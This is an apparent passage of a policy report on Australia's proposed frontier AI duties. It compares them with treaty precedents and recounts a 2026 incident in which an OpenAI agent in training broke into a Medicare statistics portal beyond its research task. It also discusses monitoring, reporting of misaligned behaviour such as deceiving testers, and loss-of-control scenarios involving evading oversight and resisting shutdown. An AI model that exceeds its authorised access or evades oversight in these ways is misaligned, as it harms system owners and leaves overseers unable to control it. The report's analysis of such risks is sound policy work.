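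One legal advantage of having a treaty first is that it can widen the federal parliament's powers, because the Constitution lets parliament make laws about external affairs, which includes carrying out treaties. But parliament can also make laws about foreign corporations and Australian trading corporations, which should cover most frontier developers without a treaty.

National rules already in operation could also make a treaty easier to write. Suppose negotiators want companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. They have to decide what counts as serious, when the 72 hours begin, and whether to include failed break-ins. A regulator that has handled fifty reports will know which definitions produce useful information, while negotiators without that experience would have to guess.

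This reply shows that an early national law is compatible with a treaty, but not that an Australian law would bring one closer. Albanese seems to hope it will. In Manila on 16 November, he told Southeast Asian leaders about Australia's "world-leading standards" and announced a cooperation package that would develop AI safety standards. But The Queenslander noted that his remarks gave little detail about how the package would be funded or carried out. Other governments may also take more interest in an existing law than in one Australia still plans to introduce.

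Australia might choose badly and have to change its law later, but this risk is fairly small because Parliament regularly amends Acts. Parliament could reduce the risk by letting the regulator accept test results from trusted foreign institutes, and by requiring a review of the Act whenever Australia joins an agreement on AI. A duty to disclose tests that the developer has already done would be easier to fit into a later treaty than a licence for every training run under a separate Australian procedure.

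### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The argument for waiting for a treaty would be stronger if one were close. Governments have issued many statements about frontier AI since 2023, but the main ones are political promises that no court could enforce. A signatory that ignored them would risk only embarrassment.

| Text | Who agreed | Strongest promise or request | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
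| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US, China and Australia, and the EU | Cooperate on understanding frontier risks | Puts no duty on any company |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Don't develop or release a model whose risks exceed a set threshold | Each company sets its own threshold |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, and the European Commission | Companies should adopt mandatory testing before release | Only a request, and neither the US nor China signed |
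| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Means little where a country has no standards |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for November 2027 | Nobody yet | Four principles for discussion | No agreed text |

The Seoul commitments have the strictest wording. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. At face value, this goes further than what the Australian government has asked for. But a company can choose a lenient threshold, judge its own compliance and revise its framework later.

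Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, initiated the September 2026 statement. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which contains three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks
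- governments should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when models cross capability thresholds

The first request is oddly worded because it asks companies for mandatory testing, which is mandatory only if somebody other than the company can require it. The leaders did not promise to pass laws, so Albanese's signature doesn't commit Australia to a testing Act. His government would still find it awkward to argue that such an Act should wait, because the leaders also wrote that industry, governments and society "must act now".

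President Donald Trump told the General Assembly a day or so later that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. US opposition is a serious obstacle to any treaty because American companies train many of the leading models. Albanese replied that the signatories had "put forward a strong position" and that he would wait for the outcome of Trump's meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping. AI was again due to be a main topic when the two presidents met in Shenzhen two months later.

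On 9 November several governments went further in Paris, this time with companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or Australia, although Albanese announced similar duties the next day.

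The Paris text contains a good argument against waiting for a treaty. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If every country waited for an international agreement before writing standards, the companies would have nothing to comply with.

The declaration also shows how far this kind of diplomacy is from treaty-making. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) had six signatory countries and did not list verification among its urgent priorities. The Dutch version, published a day later, has nine countries and adds verification to the list. Revising a published text this way gathers support quickly, but governments could not do the same with a treaty that parliaments had to ratify.

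### Britain's decision to seek principles first

Britain is the clearest current example of a government putting international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is no timetable for a bill.

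Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

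Britain has some reason to seek international agreement before legislating. Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for one set of global principles, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. If Britain had just passed its own Act, it might appear to be promoting that Act. Burnham also told the committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that the four principles were meant to start a conversation.

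But the evidence Burnham presented suggests that a year is a long time to wait. In a transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that the national cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to Business Quarter, he conceded that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit.

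In September, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for "immediate action" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complaining that the law did not cover the companies that create and shape AI systems. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. The government may therefore be putting international principles first partly to postpone a domestic argument.

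Britain is legislating on cyber security without waiting for a treaty. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham seems to want international agreement before imposing duties on AI developers, but not before imposing them on the organisations that attackers target.

Australia would probably lose more than Britain by copying this approach. Britain has a well-established institute, and its latest budget put another £500 million into a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. Australia's AISI has about A$30 million over four years. It has an agreement with Anthropic for joint safety evaluations, but Australia has much less to offer a developer that would rather not cooperate. Australia also won't be chairing the G20, so it has no reputation as a broker to protect.

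Even a completely successful G20 summit in Manchester would not produce a treaty. The leaders work by consensus, which gives the US and China a veto, and they issue declarations that each country carries out as it likes. If Australia waited for the compact, it would still have to answer the same drafting questions in late 2027.

### CFC sprays before the Montreal Protocol

Supporters of early national action often point to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US and Sweden moved to ban CFCs in most sprays in 1978, and Canada and Norway followed. In September 1987 governments agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which originally required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It took effect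 in January 1989.

The order of events doesn't prove that the bans caused the treaty, and they may have hindered agreement for several years. In the talks of the mid-1980s, the countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted a worldwide spray ban. The European Community, which had instead capped its CFC production capacity, wanted a worldwide capacity cap. Each side proposed the rule that would cost it least, and in March 1985 they signed a framework convention with no limits on CFCs.

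The bans did show that companies could replace CFCs in sprays cheaply, and they reduced American use considerably, since sprays had accounted for about half of it. The reduction didn't last worldwide, because other uses kept growing. In May 1985, British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the problem much harder to dismiss.

National law also mattered just before the treaty. American companies had already lost their spray market, and an environmental group had sued to force wider controls. By September 1986 the main American industry alliance supported an international limit. A company that expects strict rules at home has a strong reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors. This is probably the best evidence that national regulation can help produce a treaty, and it comes from the country that made the most CFCs.

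An Australian AI law would put much less pressure on developers than that. Its duties would apply to OpenAI and its rivals alike in a small market, so they would not lead OpenAI to regard its rivals as unfairly unregulated. American or Chinese rules would be a closer equivalent. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air, whereas nobody can yet reliably detect a secret training run from outside. The two cases are more alike in how domestic law can inform a treaty's content. Experience with spray bans gave negotiators evidence about costs, and Australian experience with testing and incident reports could do the same. The deadlock of 1985 suggests that Australia should avoid making its law so distinctive that the government feels obliged to defend it abroad.

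### Belgium's landmine ban

Belgium is a better match for Australia because it was a middle-sized country acting on a problem that larger countries dominated. In March 1995 it became the first country to ban anti-personnel landmines by law. In December 1997, less than three years later, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning them. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

Belgium's ban on landmines gave campaigners a precedent, and other countries soon announced restrictions of their own. Belgium also hosted a conference in June 1997 at which 97 governments declared their support for signing a treaty that year. But non-governmental organisations had been campaigning since 1992. In May 1996 a UN conference working by consensus agreed only to tighten limits on how armies used mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a full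 ban within about a year, whether or not the major powers joined. His invitation probably did more than Belgium's law to produce the treaty, though it would have been a stranger proposal if no country had yet banned mines.

The US, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The treaty was still worth having, because each member destroyed its own stockpile and stopped laying mines, which left fewer mines that could kill civilians. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic countries gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia.

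An AI treaty without the US and China would achieve far less than one that included them. The Netherlands and Kenya weren't going to train frontier models, so promising not to wouldn't reduce the danger much. They could still agree on shared conditions for selling models in their countries, and a large enough group of buyers might have some influence on developers. The September call looks like the start of such a group, but the leaders haven't agreed to refuse a model that fails a test.

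The departures from the landmine treaty also show how difficult it would be to keep a limit on AI development. Governments left when they decided that landmines might help them survive an invasion, and many people in Washington and Beijing already think about advanced AI in those terms. A duty to disclose test results would require much less of governments, so it may be more likely to last.

### National cloning bans and the UN declaration

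Human cloning is the strongest example for people who doubt that national laws lead to treaties. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce a baby, including Britain in 2001 and Australia in 2002. Germany already had a ban. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a worldwide ban on cloning babies, a practice almost every government said it opposed.

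The talks failed because governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban cloning embryos for medical research. Some, including the US, would accept only a treaty that did. Others, including Britain, had deliberately allowed that research and would not sign such a treaty. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Australia voted for the declaration, then changed its own law in 2006 to let scientists clone embryos for research under licence.

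National laws may have hardened the British position, but they didn't create the disagreement, which was about the moral status of embryos. The laws also kept working after the treaty failed, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. That is partly because cloning people would be dangerous and hardly anyone wants to do it. Demand for AI is far greater, so it is much harder to control with scattered national rules.

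The AI debate has a similar disagreement. Many governments support testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting, which appear in the September call, the Paris Declaration and Burnham's four principles. Far fewer would accept a ban on superintelligence or a cap on training. If supporters of a ban refused to sign anything weaker, they could end up with a declaration and no treaty, like the governments that held out for a total ban on cloning. If they signed a treaty on testing and reporting, they could still argue for a cap, and inspectors would gain some experience before having to enforce any cap.

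## The Medicare breach and the rules proposed in November 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that reports Medicare statistics. The agent does not seem to have reached any patient's records, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor. But OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Ministers cited the breach in November when they proposed binding duties for frontier developers.

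### What happened between June and September

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

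These details appear in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released the messages on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

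OpenAI was training the model at the time and used it only internally. It had not given the model the safeguards it puts on public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI's security team wrote in its email to Services Australia that the agent had read some internal files and settings and created a small test file. The team said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

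| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security team finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the weakness is real and alerts other executives |
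| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AISI and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Albanese reveals it at the United Nations |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |

The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, and the government took another nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office.

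The government's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's, but it was also embarrassing. OpenAI's email reporting that its own agent had broken into a government server went unread in a public inbox for a day and a half. Staff then took a weekend and two working days to confirm the report. Some checking was reasonable, since agencies get many false alarms, but staff could have called the AISI before they finished. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

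No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but Services Australia held this data, and the agent had apparently not accessed personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure have to report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours, but that duty also falls on the victim, because Parliament wrote both laws on the assumption that attackers would not report their own breaches.

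### The joint committee and OpenAI's apology

OpenAI had to answer questions in public because a parliamentary inquiry was already under way. The federal parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, a month after Albanese promised national standards and a month before the government heard about the breach. The chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, said the aim was to give parliament "something really meaningful" to consider as Australia planned its course on AI. Much of the committee's work concerned copyright, data centres and jobs.

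OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman did not, and Pearlman (2026) alluded to his absence in the headline *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Kwon apologised that OpenAI's models had "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to" and said the company should have handled its response better. By then OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site.

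Anthropic appeared at the same hearing. It said that a review of its own records had found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems.

Kwon described two main changes. OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It would also report incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The monitoring addresses the 54 days before OpenAI knew of the breach, and immediate reporting addresses the 29 days it then took to disclose it. Both changes are voluntary, so OpenAI could drop them. But Kwon also said the company would support a mandatory reporting framework. Such a framework would add little burden for OpenAI if it intends to report anyway, and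 it would bind competitors that have made no such promise.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW, wrote in the Guardian that it was "disappointing" that committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't sent it those questions in advance (Brookes 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). The Australia Institute, a progressive think tank, also questioned whether the inquiry was "a corporate sales pitch" in the headline of The Point's *AI Select Committee*, which it published.

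On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The first proposal is more intrusive than anything the government has since announced. An expert working inside the company might have heard about the Medicare breach in August, whereas an outside evaluator sees only the model that the company hands over.

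Senator Pocock, a member of the committee, said the Prime Minister's office had checked the letter before it was sent. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), a senior adviser had made suggestions on a copy and written "fine" next to some passages. Briskey and Duniam, the co-chair, insisted that the committee was working independently. Either way, the letter is not strong evidence that parliament pushed a reluctant government into acting, because the government had seen it in advance and was evidently comfortable with much of it.

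### The six duties

Albanese announced the new protections on 10 November, two weeks before the committee's final report. Mills (2026) counts six obligations in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. White's summary in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists six measures, but two of them overlap, so the government may divide them differently.

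Developers would have to assess the risks of their systems, and the effect of this requirement depends largely on which risks the Act names. The large companies already check whether a model could help a customer build a weapon or attack a network, but the Medicare agent was doing a job for OpenAI and was not misused by a customer.

Companies would also have to keep a safety and security framework and disclose it on an ongoing basis. Ongoing disclosure is useful because a company that weakened its framework could not quietly leave the old version on its website. It is less clear whether the public would see these disclosures or only the regulator. The requirement also would not ensure that a framework is good unless the regulator could reject one that is too lax.

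"Additional cyber security safeguards" usually means measures to keep intruders out, for example so that nobody steals a model's trained parameters. In June, the danger came from inside OpenAI and reached a server in Australia. A law that used the usual meaning could make OpenAI's own systems very secure without protecting Services Australia.

The duty to maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment comes closest to fixing that. If the drafters define them broadly enough, these controls would include limits on which websites a model in training can reach, and a monitor that stops the model when it goes outside those limits. The duty would also apply to models that the company never releases, whereas rules that apply only from release would not have covered the Medicare agent.

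Campaigners have asked for independent evaluation longer than for any of the other duties. Xinhua reported that companies would have to allow it. But an evaluator who gets a week with the public version of a model will learn much less than one who gets two months with a version that has no safeguards, and an evaluation after release can't stop the release.

The last duty is to notify the government of incidents quickly. This would have saved Australia most of the 29-day reporting delay, but not the 54 days before anyone noticed the breach. The government is responsible for its own nine-day delay. Companies facing a tight deadline also need somewhere to send reports other than an inbox that staff check once a day.

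### A regulator and a separate evaluator

Under the government's proposal, a new regulator would enforce the duties and the AISI, which sits in the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This keeps the government's April promise that the AISI would not be a regulator.

A decent argument for the split is that developers may be franker with an evaluator that can't fine them. But developers will soon treat the AISI and the regulator as one body if the AISI passes on everything it finds, and if it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to build its own technical staff. The Act will need to specify which findings the AISI shares with the regulator.

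The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set capability requirements for the people who evaluate models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive, Prins Ralson, said. The society has an interest in formal requirements for its own profession, but the question is a good one because the AISI has about A$7.5 million a year and the people it needs can earn far more at the companies it would be checking. When the government announced the institute, Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) warned that its success would depend on its leadership and focus.

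Another possible problem is that the same office has two jobs that may conflict. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* lists them as designing and legislating the AI standards and working to "unlock AI training in Australia". An office that needs OpenAI to build in Australia may not want to write rules that OpenAI dislikes. This is a reason to give the regulator real independence once it exists, though that independence wouldn't help while the standards are being drafted.

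The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach the security and safety duties, refuse independent checks, or fail to notify the government quickly.

### The rapid review and a "failure to prevent" offence

The government had commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies in September, after it learned of the breach. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and said it had accepted them all. It has not published the full report, apparently for national security reasons. That may be justified, but outsiders can judge the government's handling of the breach only from the emails that Payman asked for. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but people outside government cannot check that claim.

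Several of the recommendations are tentative. Under them, the government would consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and consider options for reforming the criminal law. It could accept these recommendations and still decide against both changes. The six duties go further on reporting because they commit the government to some form of mandatory notification.

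"Misaligned behaviour" means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it, which covers much more than cyber incidents. A model deceiving its testers would count, even though this harms nobody outside the company. Such reports could be the most valuable part of the scheme for anyone worried about loss of control, because they would show how often models misbehave before the misbehaviour does damage.

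There could also be very many of them. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and an earlier headline on Bot Mutiny's site put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day. Counting every small deviation would overwhelm the regulator, but the government would lose most of the early warning if only actual harm counted.

The proposed changes to criminal law respond to a problem with prosecuting a company for what its agent does. Under one of the main federal hacking offences, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to access restricted data and knew they had no permission. As far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge in June. Some Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges on a technicality, he did not answer directly.

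Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The review suggested a standalone offence for this, which would apply when a model does something harmful and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Australia already has an offence of this type for bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone in charge knew about the bribe. Under a similar offence for AI, a company that tested and monitored its systems would be in a better position than one that chose not to, because a company would need records of that work for its defence.

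The comparison isn't perfect. Bribery is already a crime when a person commits it, so companies know what they must prevent. A model can't commit a crime, so Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct", and the definition might not cover reading internal files on a statistics server. "Reasonable steps" is also hard to define because the best available precautions change every few months.

The offence could also undermine the reporting duty. If a company must report its agent's misbehaviour and prosecutors can use the report against it, its lawyers will want its reports to be late and vague. Aviation deals with this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Australian courts generally can't admit a Transport Safety Bureau investigation report as evidence in a civil or criminal case. Drafters could give incident reports some of the same protection while letting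 police gather evidence in other ways.

### What the government has not defined

Nobody knows exactly which companies the law would cover. A statute would need a more precise definition than "frontier AI companies operating in Australia". A threshold based on company size would clearly cover OpenAI. One based on a model's capabilities would relate more directly to the danger, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the duty to test it applied. It is harder still to work out how the law would reach a company with no Australian office.

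It is also unclear whether the regulator could block a release. If it can only penalise breaches of the six duties, a developer that has complied with all of them could release a new model even after the AISI finds that it gives real help to somebody making a biological weapon. The government could prevent that with a power to delay releases, or with a duty on developers to bring a risk below some level before release.

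Mills writes that the government has yet to specify civil penalties, so it is unclear how large a "significant" penalty would be. The digital duty of care sets its top penalty at 5% of a company's global revenue, while the Privacy Act allows A$50 million or more for the worst breaches. A fixed amount large enough to deter an Australian start-up might be trivial for Google.

Another issue is the meaning of "rapidly". California's frontier law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If that period had started on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 27 August instead of 10 September. But the Californian definition covers loss of control only where it causes death or injury, so it would probably have excluded the Medicare breach. The drafters should therefore put more effort into defining an incident than into setting the reporting deadline.

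Reports also differ on timing. Mills expects the legislation in early 2027, which was still Albanese's target as of July. Information Age gives only the year, 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that new AI laws would start in 2027. That is more ambitious, because a bill that reaches Parliament in March 2027 could easily take until 2028 to apply to anyone.

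### What the campaigners got

The proposal gives campaigners much of what they had asked for. The table compares it with the main requests from the last few years.

| Request | Who made it | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute that evaluates models | Australians for AI Safety and others | Yes. The AISI would carry out the assessments |
| Compulsory independent testing | Noetel | Yes, but timing and depth of access undefined |
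| A published safety framework | Good Ancestors | Disclosure, though perhaps not to the public |
| A scorecard for each model | Good Ancestors | None reported |
| Incident reporting | Noetel; Good Ancestors, which would have started with a voluntary scheme | Yes, and mandatory from the start |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Noetel | None reported |
| Stricter standards for open-weight models | Good Ancestors | None reported |
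| A licence to train and release a model | Jay | None reported |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses of AI | The March 2025 open letter | Outside this proposal |

The government may go further than most campaigners did on fines and criminal offences. Good Ancestors named no fine in its submissions, and none of these requests included a criminal offence.

The lack of whistleblower protection could matter a lot. OpenAI's staff knew about the breach at least four weeks before Services Australia did. With a protected channel, an employee in that position could lawfully warn the Australian government, although an American employee might also need protection under American law.

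Campaigners had tried unsuccessfully to get AI into cyber security law before the Medicare breach prompted the proposed rules. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on proposed cyber laws, recommended a safety institute and called for the explanatory material to mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. It also recommended that the government use its existing risk management powers against national security risks from AI.

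### Reactions to the proposal

The opposition has not opposed the idea of frontier duties, at least in the committee. Duniam put the Liberal Party's name to the October letter, which called for independent checks, but in public stressed copyright and sovereignty, warning that Australia had limited time to pursue AI on its own terms before big technology companies or foreign powers dictated them. That is compatible with supporting the bill or wanting a much lighter one. The Coalition's refusal to vote for the digital duty of care shows that it can agree there is a problem without voting for a bill to address it.

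The committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November. The committee noted the proposed regulator and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also backed data centres and frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved and some computing capacity reserved for local use.

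Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes the senator saying that Labor and the Coalition were not taking the risks seriously and seemed "hellbent" on attracting American companies. Pocock wanted a 5% levy on data centre revenue and a pause on approving new centres until strict rules were in place. These demands are mostly about power, water and money, and would do little about an agent that OpenAI trains in the United States. The broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because a government trying to win investment from the companies it plans to regulate will be tempted to settle the undefined parts of the rules in their favour.

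Industry said less about the frontier duties than about the other proposals. Technology executives told Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* that the committee's recommendations were a solid start, if someone acted on them. Most Australian firms use models but don't train them, so the six duties would cost them nothing directly. Des Viranna of Altis Consulting, speaking after Kwon's apology, thought businesses should not rely on either side. Viranna welcomed OpenAI's commitments but said they came "only when a parliament asked for them", and that the most important protections have to come from inside each organisation. Consultants have an interest in giving this advice, but it is sensible for a company that runs agents. It wouldn't have helped Services Australia much, because the agent that broke in was not one it ran.

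### The breach or the extinction warnings

News reports, such as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), treated the regulator as a reaction to the breach. Ministers encouraged this reading. Albanese said the incident was "completely unacceptable" and could not be allowed to happen again. He added that its direct effects were minor, but that something similar elsewhere might be more serious. Burke talked about criminal law, and Marles about cyber defence. None of them mentioned extinction in their reported remarks that day.

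The order of events complicates this account. The Prime Minister's department opened its consultation on the AI standards on 18 September, and the safety conditions for frontier training already included incident reporting. The Prime Minister's office learned of the Medicare breach about a day later. Unless someone in the department had heard early from Services Australia and hurriedly rewrote the paper, officials had decided on incident reporting before they knew about the breach.

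Charlton had set out the reasoning even earlier, in July, when he said frontier AI required a response to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence was undeniable it might be too late to get ahead of them. This is essentially the argument the 2023 campaigners had made to Husic. It doesn't depend on a risk of extinction, but people use it when they argue about extinction, and a rule against hacking can be justified without it. The review's term "misaligned behaviour" also comes from the research field those campaigners wanted the government to take seriously.

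However, the government never agreed to a pause, the most famous request of 2023. In the July speech, Albanese said that no government could "press pause on all of this" and that his wouldn't want to. At the United Nations he listed loss of control among the dangers of AI, but in the same weeks he still described AI as an opportunity to seize while reducing the risks.

The warnings probably had an indirect effect. They helped to create an institute and a group of officials working on frontier risk, who had ideas ready when ministers suddenly needed them. The breach seems to have widened the scope of the rules. The September conditions applied to companies training models in Australia, which OpenAI was not doing when its agent got into the portal. By November the proposed duties covered every frontier company operating in the country, with a regulator, penalties and possibly a new crime. Nothing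 else in those eight weeks seems likely to have persuaded a government that was courting the same companies to go so much further.

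## How strong the extinction-risk claim is, and whether the law depends on it

The ministers who announced the November duties did not mention extinction, but many people who had called for such duties did. Their argument combines three claims: AI could kill everyone, the chance of this is high enough to matter, and an Australian law would reduce it. Someone can accept the first claim but put the chance at one in a million, or put it at 20% but think nothing the Australian government does will change it.

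### How AI could kill everyone

Most of the proposed routes involve loss of control, engineered pathogens or war.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company builds a system much more capable than people, with goals that differ from those its developers intended. Even without malice, the system might act against people because they could switch it off, or use up resources that they need to live. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that governments use, says systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down for this to happen, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

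The main objection is that many things have to go wrong in sequence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar lists them in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction:

- By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
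- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some of the systems in use then seek power and do more than US$1 trillion of damage (65%).

Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would not end humanity, and Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%. Splitting the argument into steps lets people disagree about a particular one. For example, someone who now considers the first step certain but keeps the other guesses would raise the 5% to about 8%.

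It is easier to imagine AI helping somebody design a disease that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. AI could also lead to war in several ways. For instance, a government might attack a rival because it fears the rival's lead in AI, and the fighting might turn nuclear. The objection to both scenarios is that some people would survive, because millions live in very remote places and others would isolate themselves or find defences.

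Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took this objection seriously. The table gives median forecasts from its "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Extinction here means a world population below 5,000.

| Cause | Kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
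|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |

The comparison is rough, because the organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards. These forecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI much more likely to kill everyone. This is probably because a hostile AI system could search for survivors, which a virus can't do. The extinction claim therefore depends mainly on loss of control, and AI-assisted pandemics and wars are better treated as very large disasters.

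Extinction from AI is hard to rule out because nobody has shown that every way it could happen is impossible. This is a weak claim, so most of the argument is about how likely extinction is.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

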